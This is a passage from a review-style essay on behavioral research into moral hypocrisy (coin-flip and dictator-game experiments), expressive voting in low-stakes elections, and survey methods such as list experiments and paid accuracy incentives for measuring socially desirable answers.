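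When the researchers had not mentioned fairness beforehand, participants facing the mirror instead brought their standards into line with their behavior, and they acted less morally. Some said that giving oneself the better task was the most moral choice, and others said that no division was morally right. A researcher who asked about their values afterwards would have found that their principles matched their conduct, but would have been wrong to conclude that the principles had guided it.

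Some participants really won the flip and had no reason to feel guilty, so the average rating after a flip could be high even if those who cheated felt terrible. To check this, Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in a second paper called *Moral hypocrisy*, used a coin with colored labels that an observer could secretly see through a tiny opening in a covered window. People who flipped and then cheated rated their choice 5.56, compared with 3.89 for people who took the better task without flipping. They did give themselves credit for the flip, but the gap was about half as large as in the earlier comparison. The same paper found no support for another innocent explanation, that participants falsified the flip because social standards were not prominent enough in their minds.

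In *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008) ran six experiments and concluded that people cheat enough to profit but not so much that they must stop thinking of themselves as honest. They proposed that people do this by not attending to moral standards and by counting more acts as acceptable. In one of their best-known results, people cheated less after being asked to recall the Ten Commandments. A group of laboratories repeated that experiment in 2018 and did not find the effect, so there is now much weaker support for the idea that a reminder alone keeps people honest.

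### Larger samples

Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, moved the design online and tested 1,151 Americans in three studies. Participants could choose five minutes of tedious arithmetic, choose twenty, or leave the decision to chance. In two studies, they flipped their own coin and reported the result. In the other, they clicked on a computerized randomizer set to assign the long task every time, so anyone who then started the short one had overridden the result.

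| Study | People who used the coin or randomizer | Those who took the better task | Losers who overrode the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batson and colleagues, 1997 | 10 | 9 (90%) | about 80%, estimated |
| Dong and colleagues, own coin | 101 | 69 (68%) | about 37%, estimated |
| Dong and colleagues, own coin, preregistered | 242 | 168 (69%) | about 39%, estimated |
| Dong and colleagues, rigged randomizer | 233 | 205 (88%) | 88%, observed |

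The basic finding holds up, but with private coins the effect is much smaller than Batson's nine out of ten, and most people who lost the flip probably accepted the dull task. The two results are compatible, because if the true share of flippers who gave themselves the better task were 69 percent, nine or more in a sample of ten would still do so about one time in seven.

The rigged randomizer produced the most cheating, which is odd because a computer can record what people do, unlike a coin flipped in private. Dong and colleagues suggest that participants may have been unsure how the randomizer worked. To make the chance to cheat obvious, the researchers also said in the instructions that participants would have to start their assigned task themselves, and some people may have taken this as permission.

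Each of these studies began by collecting value statements. Participants rated how much it mattered to them to have traits such as being honest, fair and caring. In the preregistered study, people who gave higher ratings were less likely to take the short task openly, but the ratings did not predict who would end up with the short task after flipping a coin in private. The ratings did predict honesty with the randomizer, where participants may have suspected that the researchers could see the result. Dong and colleagues conclude that saying morality is central to oneself partly reflects a wish to present oneself well.

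That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the private-coin data justify. About half of the flippers win honestly, and the records don't show which winners cheated. That uncertainty could easily hide a modest link between professed values and honesty, and the one study that could identify every cheat did find one.

### Do people mean to obey the coin?

Batson's account implies that many flippers want credit for using a fair procedure but intend to ignore the result if they lose. The private flip cannot show this, because people who planned to cheat and people who gave in after losing produce the same results. A better test is to offer a flip that nobody can rig, since someone who wants only to appear fair should lose interest in it.

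Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, ran such a test with 256 people across three studies, using the dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say. When dictators could flip a coin in private, all 26 who did ended up with the larger payoff. Honest flips would produce that result about once in 67 million tries. When the dictators could not fudge the flip, only four of 32 chose it. Lönnqvist and colleagues infer that these people were knowingly managing the impression they made.

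Their questionnaires support this reading. Hypocrisy was more common among people who valued conformity, or meeting other people's expectations. People who valued universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, were more likely to act with integrity. So professed values did go with better conduct in some cases, depending on the value.

Lin and Miller (2021), in *A dynamic perspective on moral choice*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think most people flip a coin hoping to win honestly and start making excuses only after they lose. *We All Want to Be Good*, an INSEAD Knowledge article about a paper Stephanie Lin co-wrote, reports that 495 of 804 participants (62 percent) chose a binding coin flip for a task with a possible $10 bonus, even though they could lose the bonus and could not override the result.

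Another of their studies shows why flipping a coin is tempting. Participants rated how happy they would be with each outcome on a seven-point scale. They gave 5.91 to winning the better task by a flip, 5.24 to simply taking it, and 3.58 to losing it by a flip. An honest flip averages about 4.75, so by these ratings a person who cared only about her own happiness should just take the task. If she can lose the flip and take the task anyway, flipping becomes the better choice as long as she would rate that outcome above about 4.57. People who choose a binding flip seem to give fairness some weight beyond their own predicted happiness.

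Lin and Miller also offered people an optional randomizer, and 54 percent clicked it. About half of those who lost and then reported an assignment were honest. Some other losers un-clicked the randomizer, as if they had never seen its result, and gave themselves the better task. Winners rarely un-clicked, so carelessness doesn't explain it. Lin and Miller take this as evidence of a change of heart, but the binding flip is better evidence for that view, because a person who had planned to cheat all along would also wait for the result and un-click only if she lost.

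The share of participants choosing a binding flip was 62 percent in one laboratory and 13 percent in another, a difference far too large to be chance. Lin and Miller had reminded their participants that people consider a coin toss the fairest method, which may have raised their figure, and the dictators in the other study were giving up money directly. Batson's later work suggests that what people stand to lose matters a good deal. Sie reports that when his participants could have the experimenter flip the coin, 80 percent of those who used a coin chose this. When the dull task carried a threat of electric shocks, the figure fell to 25 percent, and half of all participants simply took the better task.

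In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, Batson and Thompson (2001) found two motives, hypocrisy and what they call overpowered integrity, in which a person intends to be moral but gives up once the personal sacrifice becomes clear. This two-motive account seems to fit the evidence as a whole best. The proportions shift with the size of the sacrifice, and no experiment so far supports a single figure for how many people are hypocrites.

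### Was it wrong to take the better task?

All of these interpretations assume that participants had a duty to share the chance of the better task, which Sie doubts. She imagines two people kneeling to help a stranger with spilled groceries when both notice an expensive bracelet on the ground. Grabbing it would be awkward, since each has an equal claim. But if one person sees the bracelet before the other arrives, she need not offer to toss a coin for it, though offering would be kind. Batson's participant resembles the person who happened to arrive first, because the other person is out of sight and will never know that there was a choice.

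On this view, the participants never broke a principle they accepted as binding. The researchers brought up fairness, and the participants agreed that a coin would be the most moral method, much as people agree that it would be admirable to give more to charity. Sie finds it remarkable that the mere word "moral" then led some people to obey the coin, made others act fairly in front of a mirror, and drove a few to deceive themselves about a rule they might have rejected on reflection. People who did not care about morality would have had no reason to do any of these things.

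*Hypocrites or maligned cooperative participants?* (2010) makes this objection using experiments. It argues that Batson's instructions made contradictory demands. Batson invited participants to pursue their own interest in private, which is normally acceptable when someone offers you a choice, but also presented an unusually generous way to behave and then asked for public ratings. When the researchers removed either demand, the apparent hypocrisy went away.

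This seriously weakens any claim that the coin studies reveal a fixed trait. It is less damaging to the idea that people can have a hypocritical motive, because ordinary life often combines the same two demands. For example, the flyer's friends praise restraint at dinner, but nobody objects when she later books a holiday alone. The result also suggests that changing the situation can reduce hypocrisy. *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?* (Walkowitz, Lönnqvist and Irlenbusch, 2013), an earlier version of the dictator research, reports a fourth study in which hypocrisy fell after people became more aware of how common it was in that situation.

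### Not finding out

Ignorance, like the coin, can let people look fair while taking more. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a dictator game. In the plain version, the dictator can take $6 and leave the other person $1, or choose $5 for each. Many people choose the equal split, which looks like a preference for fairness.

The researchers then hid the other person's payoffs. The dictator knew that one option paid her $6 and the other $5, but not whether the $6 option was good or bad for the other person. She could find out for free by clicking a button. A dictator who wanted a fair outcome had a reason to click, but many did not, and generosity fell significantly. Dana and colleagues also found less generosity when the dictator could leave the other person unsure what had caused the outcome.

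Dictators may have been trying to impress the experimenter as well as themselves. In a comment on the wiggle room result, Larson and Capra (2009) ran a double-blind version, in which the experimenter could not link choices to people, and controlled for other explanations. They confirmed the finding, which makes it hard to explain by a wish to impress the experimenter. It fits better with a wish to protect one's self-image, because a person who never learns that her choice cost someone $4 does not have to think of herself as someone who would do that.

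*Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, a review of such studies, argues that people mainly pursue self-interest as long as they can appear fair to others and even to themselves. That claim is too broad for the evidence above, since some people click the button and then split the money equally, and others choose a coin flip that they cannot undo.

### How listeners judge moral talk

In 2016 the psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested whether condemning a wrong earns trust. One player saw another refuse to share money and could pay to punish him. An observer then decided how much money to entrust to the first player. Observers entrusted more to players who had punished, and those players returned more. When the first player could also share money herself, observers relied less on punishment, because sharing was a more direct sign of character.

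Punishing in that game costs money, so it can separate trustworthy people from others, as signaling models require. Most condemnation is only verbal, and Jordan and colleagues studied this kind in 2017, in online studies that PsyPost reported. Readers thought better of a character who condemned a bad act than of one who directly denied doing it. The effect reversed when the character turned out to be guilty. In one study she illegally downloaded music, and readers thought worse of her if she had condemned the practice than if she had simply denied doing it.

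This is surprising if lying is what people object to, because only the denial was literally a lie. Jordan and colleagues argue that condemnation signals good character more strongly than denial does, so it misleads listeners more when it is false. Consistent with this explanation, readers disliked ordinary hypocrites more than honest ones, who admit to the act they condemn.

False signals cannot fully explain why people condemn hypocrisy. *Moral cleansing as hypocrisy* (O'Connor, Effron and Lucas, 2020) reports seven experiments with 3,468 people. Participants read about people who did good in secret, such as a tobacco seller who gave anonymously to an anti-smoking cause. His public conduct was worse than his private conduct, so he had sent nobody a false signal. Participants still found him more hypocritical than a tobacco seller who gave to an unrelated cause. O'Connor and colleagues argue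 that people resent undeserved moral benefits, including an unearned clear conscience. This is hard to reconcile with theories that the norm against hypocrisy exists only to keep moral talk informative.

Listeners can also penalize honesty. In six studies with 3,545 people, *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) found that speakers who said lying is sometimes acceptable, and who lied, were judged more harshly than speakers who said it is never acceptable and lied anyway. Huppert's flexible speakers lowered the standard itself, whereas the honest hypocrite in Jordan's study escaped the penalty because she kept the strict standard and admitted falling short of it. By the same logic, a woman who says "I want to fly less, and I still fly" should do better than one who says that some flights are fine, even if the second statement describes her views more accurately.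 Collections of value statements therefore probably contain more absolutes than people actually believe.

A strict statement is still risky. People seem more hypocritical when they violate a belief they expressed confidently than one they expressed with doubt, according to a summary of research for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). The researchers attribute this to surprise. Participants found someone's change of mind less surprising and less hypocritical when they learned that she had overheard good arguments against her old position.

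People who claim to be moral do not reliably apply their standards evenly. Young (2023) describes research by Dong and colleagues in which people who claimed a strong moral character could be more prone to judge others harshly and themselves leniently, especially if they cared more about managing their reputation. In the first experiment, 198 people in the Netherlands, mostly students, judged scenarios about moral transgressions.

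People seem to respond to the reputational rewards for condemning selfishness even when nobody is watching. In anonymous online experiments that Jordan published with David Rand in 2020, people reported more outrage at a selfish person, and paid more to punish him, when they had no chance to show their own goodness by sharing money. If others were watching, punishing would help their reputation most in that situation. Jordan and Rand infer that people follow a rule of thumb that their reputation is usually at stake. People who have just declined to share may instead feel that they are in no position to condemn selfishness, though the paper gives some evidence against this. If Jordan and Rand are right, making a survey anonymous does not stop reputation from influencing the answers, because respondents still follow this rule out of habit.

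### Which value is the flipper's own?

Suppose a participant flips the coin, loses and takes the better task anyway. Lönnqvist and colleagues would say that she wanted both the money and a good reputation. Lin and Miller would say that she valued fairness, but not enough. Sie would allow that she may never have accepted the coin flip as binding. Experiments can narrow down the explanation further than observing her in one situation, because a researcher can offer her a flip whose result she cannot override. If she refuses that flip but willingly flips in private, she probably cared more about appearing fair than about a fair result.

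Knowing a participant's motive in the laboratory does not settle which of her values a helper should act on. If she is fairer in front of a mirror, we could equally say that the mirror reminds her of what she really cares about or that it pressures her, as a watching neighbor would. The data fit both descriptions, and choosing between them requires a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be inferred from behavior.

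People's stated principles can also change. In *Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences*, Rustichini and Villeval asked people for principles of fairness in three games before they knew which position they would occupy, then compared these principles with how they played for real money. Afterwards people revised their principles, but only in games where their choices had no strategic consequence. Hypocrisy was more common among selfish and powerful players. People may also hold several principles and apply whichever one is convenient, an idea that *Moral Motive Selection in the Lying-Dictator Game* tests by setting moral motives against each other. Someone who does this can sincerely believe in every principle she cites while still choosing among them out of self-interest.

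People's words and conduct may differ partly because people predict their own behavior poorly. In *What we say and what we do*, people chose between keeping money and sparing another person electric shocks. They kept more money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical, even though they had met the other person and received a sample shock themselves. Those who answered the hypothetical question may have been describing what they hoped they would do rather than trying to look good.

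Sie cites research by Tanner and Carlston that separates how people hope to act from how they expect to act. People who answer only one question about a moral choice tend to describe ideal conduct. When researchers first ask people what they would do in an ideal world and then what they will actually do, people's predictions come much closer to their behavior.

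## Experimental elections in which a moral vote costs almost nothing

A vote in a large election is a real choice, unlike an answer to a hypothetical question, but it almost never changes the outcome. *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting* (Tyran and Wagner, 2016) cites an estimate that a single ballot in the 2008 US presidential election had, on average, a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result.

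In 1993 the economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky argued that elections let people vote for ideals they would not pay for. A shopper who picks a greener, more expensive product pays the difference herself, but a voter who supports a green tax pays it only if it passes, and her vote will almost certainly not change the outcome. She may therefore vote for the satisfaction of supporting the tax rather than to affect the result, which economists call expressive voting. Brennan and James Buchanan had earlier compared such voters to sports fans, who cheer out of loyalty and don't expect their shouting to win the match.

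Gordon Tullock proposed a thought experiment along these lines in 1971. Perhaps no one in a group would give $100 to charity if asked individually, but a majority may still vote for a tax that takes $100 from each of them for the same charity. This is because a yes vote costs the voter $100 only if it decides the outcome.

### How a moral vote becomes affordable

Suppose the woman who says she cares about the environment is voting on a levy to protect it. If the levy passes, she will pay m = $10. Voting for it gives her satisfaction worth e = $0.50, whether or not it passes. Her vote costs her money only if it decides the result, which has probability p. She votes for the levy when

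e > p × m.

Suppose each of the other voters is equally likely to vote yes or no. In an electorate of five, her vote decides the result if the other four split two against two. This happens in six of the 16 equally likely voting patterns, so p is 0.375 and a yes vote has an expected cost of $3.75.

| Voters | Chance that her vote decides | Expected cost of a yes vote | Her vote | Expected cost if the others lean 60 to 40 |
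|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | $3.75 | No | $3.46 |
| 101 | 0.080 | $0.80 | No | $0.10 |
| 1,001 | 0.025 | $0.25 | Yes | Practically zero |

Her vote changes at about 255 voters, although her values are the same in every row. The last column shows that a lopsided race has the same effect as a large electorate. If each of the others favors one side with probability 0.6, she already votes for the levy when there are 101 voters. She can act only on her beliefs about the race, so participants in several of the experiments below were also asked how they expected others to vote.

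She may also want the levy to pass. If its passing is worth b to her, the rule becomes

e > p × (m − b).

A voter whose b is more than $10 supports the levy in an electorate of any size because she wants the result, so a moral vote doesn't prove that she is voting expressively. The low-cost theory of expressive voting predicts that people will vote morally more often as p falls. If enough of them do, large electorates will choose moral options more often than small ones whose members have the same preferences, a pattern researchers call moral bias.

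### Referendums on giving the money away

Tyran (2004), in *Voting when money and morals conflict*, tested the theory with a proposal to tax everyone and donate the revenue. According to Tyran and Wagner, the experimenter gave about $10 to each of 220 participants in classrooms. In one version, everyone lost the money if enough people voted yes. In the other, only those who voted yes lost it. Tyran also varied the share of yes votes needed, from 1 to 99 percent, and asked people how they thought the others would vote.

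In the version where everyone pays, a yes vote is cheap for anyone who expects a clear result either way. If the proposal needs half the votes, a voter who expects 10 percent approval risks no more by voting yes than one who expects 90 percent. The low-cost theory predicts many yes votes from both and fewer from people who expect a close result. But people were more likely to vote yes the more yes votes they expected from others. This doesn't fit a purely instrumental account either, since someone who cares only about the result should vote for the result she prefers, however she expects others to vote.

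Tyran's finding looks like bandwagon voting, in which people enjoy being on the winning side. Tyran and Wagner count this as expressive in a sense, because such voters don't care about the outcome. On this view, voters' forecasts of how others would vote changed how satisfying a yes vote was, but not how much it cost. Alternatively, people who already meant to vote yes may have based their forecasts on their own intentions, assuming that others were like them.

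Bischoff and Egbert (2013), as described by Tyran and Wagner, partly dealt with this problem by giving people different information about approval in earlier referendums. Across eight referendums with 418 participants, people voted for donations more often when they thought the charity was important, when it was popular with others, and when they thought their own vote was unlikely to matter. All three motives seem to have played a part, but the study did not measure their relative strength.

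The price of a moral vote may also matter only to some people. In a 1996 experiment by Alastair Fischer, 82 students voted under eight rules on whether 200 Australian dollars would go to one of them, drawn at random, or to a charity. Sixty-two made the same choice under every rule. Among the other 20, votes that might affect the outcome differed significantly from votes that could not.

### Drawing one ballot at random

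An experimenter cannot fix p, the chance that one vote decides the outcome, in a majority vote because it depends on how everyone else votes. Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) solved this by picking one voter at random and carrying out her choice, so that each of n voters had exactly a 1/n chance of deciding. Their 104 participants chose between an equal option, which paid everyone moderately and had the higher total, and one that paid voters more but left non-voting members worse off. As the chance of deciding fell from 100 percent to 9 percent, those who voted became more likely to choose the equal option, and that option won more often, as the moral bias hypothesis predicts.

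Borah (2019), in *Voting Expressively*, explains why people who care only about results would not switch from the selfish option to the moral one when their vote is less likely to count. Someone who picks the selfish option when she alone decides has shown that she prefers it. Voting for the moral option makes her preferred result less likely, whether her ballot has a 100 percent or a 9 percent chance of counting, so she should choose the selfish option in both cases.

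Two details limit what the result shows about moral conviction. Fewer than half of those who voted chose the ethical option. Also, as a single vote became less likely to decide the outcome, selfish votes fell faster than ethical votes rose, so more people abstained. Voting carried a small fee, which a selfish voter has little reason to pay when their vote will probably not change the result. The moral bias therefore came partly from selfish people abstaining.

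A selfish voter has little reason to be careful when her ballot almost never counts, and her mistakes can also look like moral votes. Moses Shayo and Alon Harel guarded against this in a 2012 experiment, described by Tyran and Wagner, by adding a third option that left other people worse off and gained the voter nothing. Their 360 participants divided $50 in groups of six. Twenty-nine percent chose an equal division when their vote had a 24 percent chance of deciding the outcome, compared with 40 percent when the chance was 0.01 percent. The difference is in the predicted direction but significant only at the 10 percent level.

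Each group also contained two observers who could decide the division but had no money at stake. Between 75 and 100 percent of them chose equality, whatever their chance of deciding. Most of the other voters with a 0.01 percent chance of deciding still voted for the unequal division, although a moral vote cost them half a cent at most. If cost were all that kept them from choosing equality, they should have voted much like the observers. These voters may have found it satisfying to support their own side, or they may not have thought in terms of expected cost.

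Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad studied 459 people in groups of nine, some of whom knew that their choices were hypothetical. They found no effect of p, the probability that a person's choice would decide the result. About half of all choices favored equalizing the money. Tyran and Wagner count two studies that clearly support the low-cost theory, three that support it weakly and four that don't support it. They also doubt that a random draw resembles ordinary voting, because it makes one person fully responsible for the result and draws attention to a probability that voters seldom consider.

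### Electorates of hundreds and of millions

Morton and Tyran (2012), in *Ethical versus Selfish Motivations and Turnout in Small and Large Electorates*, studied majority votes with 6 to 600 voters, none of them recruited as students. Among voters who would have earned more from the other option, 9 to 15 percent voted for the ethical one, and this share did not rise in larger electorates. When the ethical option had only minority support, 10 to 15 percent of the voters it would have paid more voted for the likely winner instead, which offset some of the moral bias.

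Abstention did not rise with the size of the electorate either, but it did rise when the researchers charged more for voting. These participants evidently responded to a stated price, but much less, if at all, to an expected cost they would have had to work out from a probability.

In *Expressive Voting and Political Ideology in a Laboratory Democracy*, Wiese and Jong-A-Pin (2016) object that earlier experimenters assumed everyone would agree on which option was moral. Their 90 participants chose between equal incomes with a smaller total and unequal incomes with a larger one. People on the left might consider the first option moral, and people on the right the second. The electorates had 3, 15, 300 or 90,000,000 members, and most members of the larger ones were simulated. The simulated voters chose at random, so even in the largest electorate a vote had very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance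 of affecting the result, far higher than in a real national election where opinion leans one way.

The theory predicted turnout well but vote choice less well. Abstention rose from 27 percent in the smallest electorate to 49 percent in the largest, and people without a clear ideology dropped out fastest, which makes sense if they had less to express. As the electorate grew, left-leaning voters kept supporting equality, but right-leaning voters also moved toward it, relative to centrists. Over the whole experiment, self-described capitalists cast 55 percent of their ballots for equal incomes, while centrists cast 50 percent of theirs that way.

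Simulated voters may also have affected the results. In electorates of 15, 61 percent of ballots were for equality when all the voters were human, compared with 52 percent when 12 were simulated. People may care less about equality when fewer real people benefit. However, Wiese and Jong-A-Pin found no significant effect of simulated voters after adjusting for other differences.

### Votes that other people can see

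In the low-cost theory, e is fixed and the cost of voting changes. In *Public Voting and Prosocial Behavior*, Morton and Ou instead kept the method of choosing a winner the same and changed who could see the votes. In one election, six voters would receive $25 each if party A won and $20 if party B won. The other four would receive $5 each if A won and $20 if B won. If all ten voted, each ballot had a one in ten chance of deciding the election, so each of the six gave up an expected 50 cents by voting for B.

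Making the votes public gave the prosocial options an advantage of 27 percent. The effect also appeared when public votes were compared with ballots that only the experimenters could see, so being seen by other voters seems to have mattered. The researchers revealed no names, but participants faced one another and could see how each person voted, so they may have cared what the others thought of them. Later, a substantial minority of those who stood to lose money still chose public voting. They may have wanted the prosocial option to win, or wanted others to see them support it.

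Social influence can still affect how people vote in a secret ballot, so their votes don't always reflect their values alone. In a separate study of bandwagon voting, Morton and Ou found that some people back a winner just for the sake of backing one, mainly when ballots are private and they know how earlier votes were distributed. This kind of bandwagon voting disappeared when voting was public.

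### Voters who preferred not to know

Momsen and Ohndorf (2022), in *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, gave 376 people in Innsbruck a series of choices between two payments, each linked to a contribution to carbon offsets. Some people decided alone, and others voted in groups of three or 11. In some of the groups of three, a random draw decided whose choice counted. In half of the sessions, participants could see both contributions. In the rest, they had to click a button to see one of them, for a nominal charge of one cent that rounding canceled.

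The table gives the share of selfish choices when the greener option paid €0.50 or €1 less.

| How people decided | Contributions shown | One contribution hidden until clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 38% | 62% |
| Random draw among three | 49% | 63% |
| Majority vote among three | 57% | 66% |
| Majority vote among 11 | 40% | 65% |

When the contributions were shown, the larger groups voted less selfishly than the groups of three, as the low-cost theory predicts. The effect disappeared when the greener option paid €1.50 or €2 less, and also when people could avoid the information, as in the experiments on moral wiggle room. In the first round, before anyone knew more choices would follow, selfish votes in groups of 11 rose from 9 percent to 45 percent when one contribution was hidden.

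Momsen and Ohndorf conclude that avoiding information replaced expressive voting as a way to escape an uncomfortable conflict between money and ideals. Some people did look at the information, and among those in groups of 11 who found a conflict, only 18 percent chose selfishly. Because these people chose to look, we cannot conclude that the information would have made the others' choices equally green. Momsen and Ohndorf also cite a field experiment by Lydia Mechtenberg and colleagues in which people's concern for their moral self-image biased how they processed information and voted, but not which information they collected.

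People who decided alone were among the least selfish, even though their choices always counted. This contradicts the distinction Brennan and Lomasky draw between markets and elections. One possible reason is that a green vote also takes money from the rest of the group, which might make a considerate person hesitate.

Larger groups also raise more money when the green side wins, which could produce the same pattern without any expressive motive. Suppose the woman voting on the levy gets no satisfaction from voting, but values each dollar raised for the environment at one cent. A levy on five people raises $50, which is worth 50 cents to her, so she votes against paying $10. A levy on 1,001 people raises $10,010, which is worth about $100 to her, so she votes for it. She would still refuse to give $10 alone, since it would be worth only 10 cents to her. Shayo and Harel avoided this problem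 by keeping their groups at six and changing only the chance that each vote would count. They found a weaker effect.

### What a cheap vote reveals

One could interpret a moral vote that costs almost nothing optimistically, as showing a person's values freed from self-interest, or skeptically, as showing only what she enjoys endorsing. The optimistic interpretation fits the economist Robin Hanson's remark that democracy leads people to vote their ideals.

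The rule e > p × (m − b) supports the skeptic's view. As p approaches zero, both the money at stake and b, the value she places on the result, stop mattering. At p = 0.0001, a voter who would pay $9 to see the levy pass and one who would pay nothing differ in expected cost by less than a tenth of a cent, so both will vote according to e. A vote that costs almost nothing therefore lets people disregard the consequences as well as their own interests.

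A vote also reveals little about the size of e. If b is zero, a yes vote among 1,001 people shows that e is above $0.25, and a no vote among 101 shows that it is below $0.80. Someone who sees only a yes vote in a national election learns only that e is positive, which could reflect a deep commitment or a passing pleasure.

Still, what people enjoy endorsing is often related to what they value. Bischoff and Egbert's participants favored charities they thought important, and Wiese and Jong-A-Pin's ideological voters kept voting when their votes hardly mattered. But e also depends on having an audience and on the prospect of winning, so we can't tell from a vote count how much of e comes from values.

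In Borah's theory, a voter can have real moral concerns and still vote for a result she doesn't want. People may give extra weight to a small chance of a good outcome, because some chance feels much better than none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the moral result is worth 6 to a voter on moral grounds but costs her 10. If she alone decided, she would choose the selfish result. But if her vote has a 0.01 chance of deciding the election and feels as if it had a 0.05 chance of bringing about the moral result, a moral vote costs her 0.10 (0.01 × 10) and gives her 0.30 (0.05 × 6), so she votes morally. If everyone reasons this way, the moral side can win unanimously even though every voter prefers the selfish result.

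Such votes can have serious consequences. Hillman (2009) argues that expressive behavior can harm both the group that engages in it and outsiders. Tyran and Wagner give the example of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Some people who had voted to leave out of patriotism or protest said afterward that they would have voted to remain if they had thought leaving was a real possibility, though they may have expressed regret to avoid blame.

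Shayo and Harel's observers are closer to the voters the optimist hopes to find in a large election. They had no money at stake, but their votes could decide what others received, so they had a reason to care about the result. Their strong support for equality is good evidence of what they thought other people should get, though it doesn't show what they would have given up themselves.

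## Surveys that vary privacy and pay for honest answers

A survey answer affects outcomes even less than a vote in a large election, so people can use it to look good or support their side with almost no consequences. Researchers measure how much of an answer is display in two main ways. The first is to change who can see the answer. If fewer people claim a virtue when nobody can trace the claim to them, the difference is social desirability bias, the part of an answer that comes from how it will look rather than what the speaker thinks. The second is to pay for correct answers, so that people who bend the facts in their party's favor lose money.

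### Hiding one answer inside a count

Someone who doesn't care about climate change may not want to tell an interviewer so. A list experiment lets her admit it without saying it. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. One group hears four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each person reports how many are true of her but not which ones. The other group hears the same four and a fifth, "I don't care much about climate change." If the average count is 2.1 in the first group and 2.5 in the second, the fifth statement accounts for the difference:

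2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4.

About 40 percent of respondents therefore hold the hidden view. If only 25 percent admit to it when an interviewer asks directly, the direct question understates the share by 15 points.

A woman who answers "three" doesn't reveal her view of climate change, but answering "five" would, so researchers choose statements that are rarely all true of the same person. The method assumes that people count honestly and that hearing the fifth statement doesn't change how they count the other four. It also produces only a group estimate, so the researcher never learns which respondents make up the 40 percent.

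This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) calculates that with 2,000 respondents and typical lists, the standard error is about 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. The true figure behind the 40 percent could easily be 32 or 48. Half the respondents never hear the sensitive statement, and the other half mix their answer to it with four irrelevant ones, so a list experiment would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct survey of 2,000. A direct question can therefore be the better choice even when some people lie. According to the paper's *Errata*, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents tends to come closer to the truth only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points.

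### Answers given out of fear

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for professing a preference one doesn't hold because of social pressure. The pressure may be only the risk of embarrassment, but under a dictatorship the wrong answer can lead to prison. Blair and colleagues cite surveys that put support for Vladimir Putin at 89 percent and support for China's central government at 93 percent. Citizens know which answer the state wants and may suspect that officials can find out who gave a different one. Because fear silences critics, the rulers also can't tell how many they have.

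People can hide their opinions because others are hiding theirs. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, everyone dislikes the mayor. One person will say so whatever happens, a second will say so once one other person has, a third once two have, and so on. Soon the whole town is complaining. But if the second person is slightly more timid and waits for two others, nobody follows the first critic. A direct survey then finds 1 percent opposed instead of 100 percent, although private opinion is the same. By some accounts, open opposition spread in a similar way in East Germany in 1989, when small protests in Leipzig showed people how many others shared their hostility to the regime.

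### What list experiments have found

Blair and colleagues gathered 264 list experiments, conducted through 2017, in which researchers expected people to overstate or understate something. They subtracted each list estimate from the matching direct answer, so a positive number means people claimed more when asked openly. The table gives the averages for the topics with the most evidence.

| Topic | Expected distortion | Average difference, in points | 95% interval |
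|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overstated | +14 | 7 to 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Understated | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Selling one's vote | Understated | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Having voted | Overstated | +7 | −1 to 14 |
| Racial prejudice | Understated | +4 | −2 to 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Understated | −1 | −7 to 4 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Understated | −1 | −8 to 6 |

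Most of the averages are below 10 points, and the largest is for the topic where honest answers are most dangerous. The results for prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, who had expected people to hide it. Respondents may have been candid about the particular attitudes in these surveys, or the lists may not have made them feel safe. The estimates are also too rough to rule out a bias of a few points. In 98 of the 264 experiments, the sample was so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth.

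The averages also hide differences between similar questions. In a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election, the direct question and the list gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a party or politician. But the list gave a clearly higher estimate of how many people's votes the money had influenced. People seem to have been more willing to admit receiving money than to admit that it had influenced their vote.

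Blair and colleagues argue that this kind of bias occurs only when a respondent has an audience in mind, thinks the audience can at least partly infer her answer, thinks it prefers a particular answer, and expects to suffer in some way if she gives another. A woman answering a telephone survey about the environment might easily meet all four conditions, with the interviewer as her audience. But she can also be her own audience, and using a list does not hide her answer from herself. If she needs to think of herself as someone who cares about the environment, she may leave the fifth statement out of her count as well.

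A small difference between direct and list answers therefore shows that privacy had little effect on what people said. They may still be protecting their self-image or, as Jordan and Rand proposed, guarding their reputation out of habit.

### Paying people to be accurate

American partisans disagree about facts as well as values. Unemployment fell from 7.1 percent in 1980 to 5.5 percent in 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency. In a 1988 survey, more than 80 percent of strong Republicans said it had fallen, but only about 30 percent of strong Democrats did. Some of those Democrats may have been misinformed. Others may have given an answer they didn't believe to show support for their side, which is called expressive responding.

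Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tried to distinguish the two using nationally representative surveys from 2004 and 2008, which 618 and 1,511 people completed. Respondents estimated economic figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. The researchers offered some of them $1 or $2 for each correct answer. To measure partisan bias, they took the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that flattered the respondent's party and subtracted the percentage that were wrong in the opposite direction. Without payment the bias was

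39.6 − 28.1 = 11.5 points,

and with payment it was 6.1 points, a reduction of nearly half.

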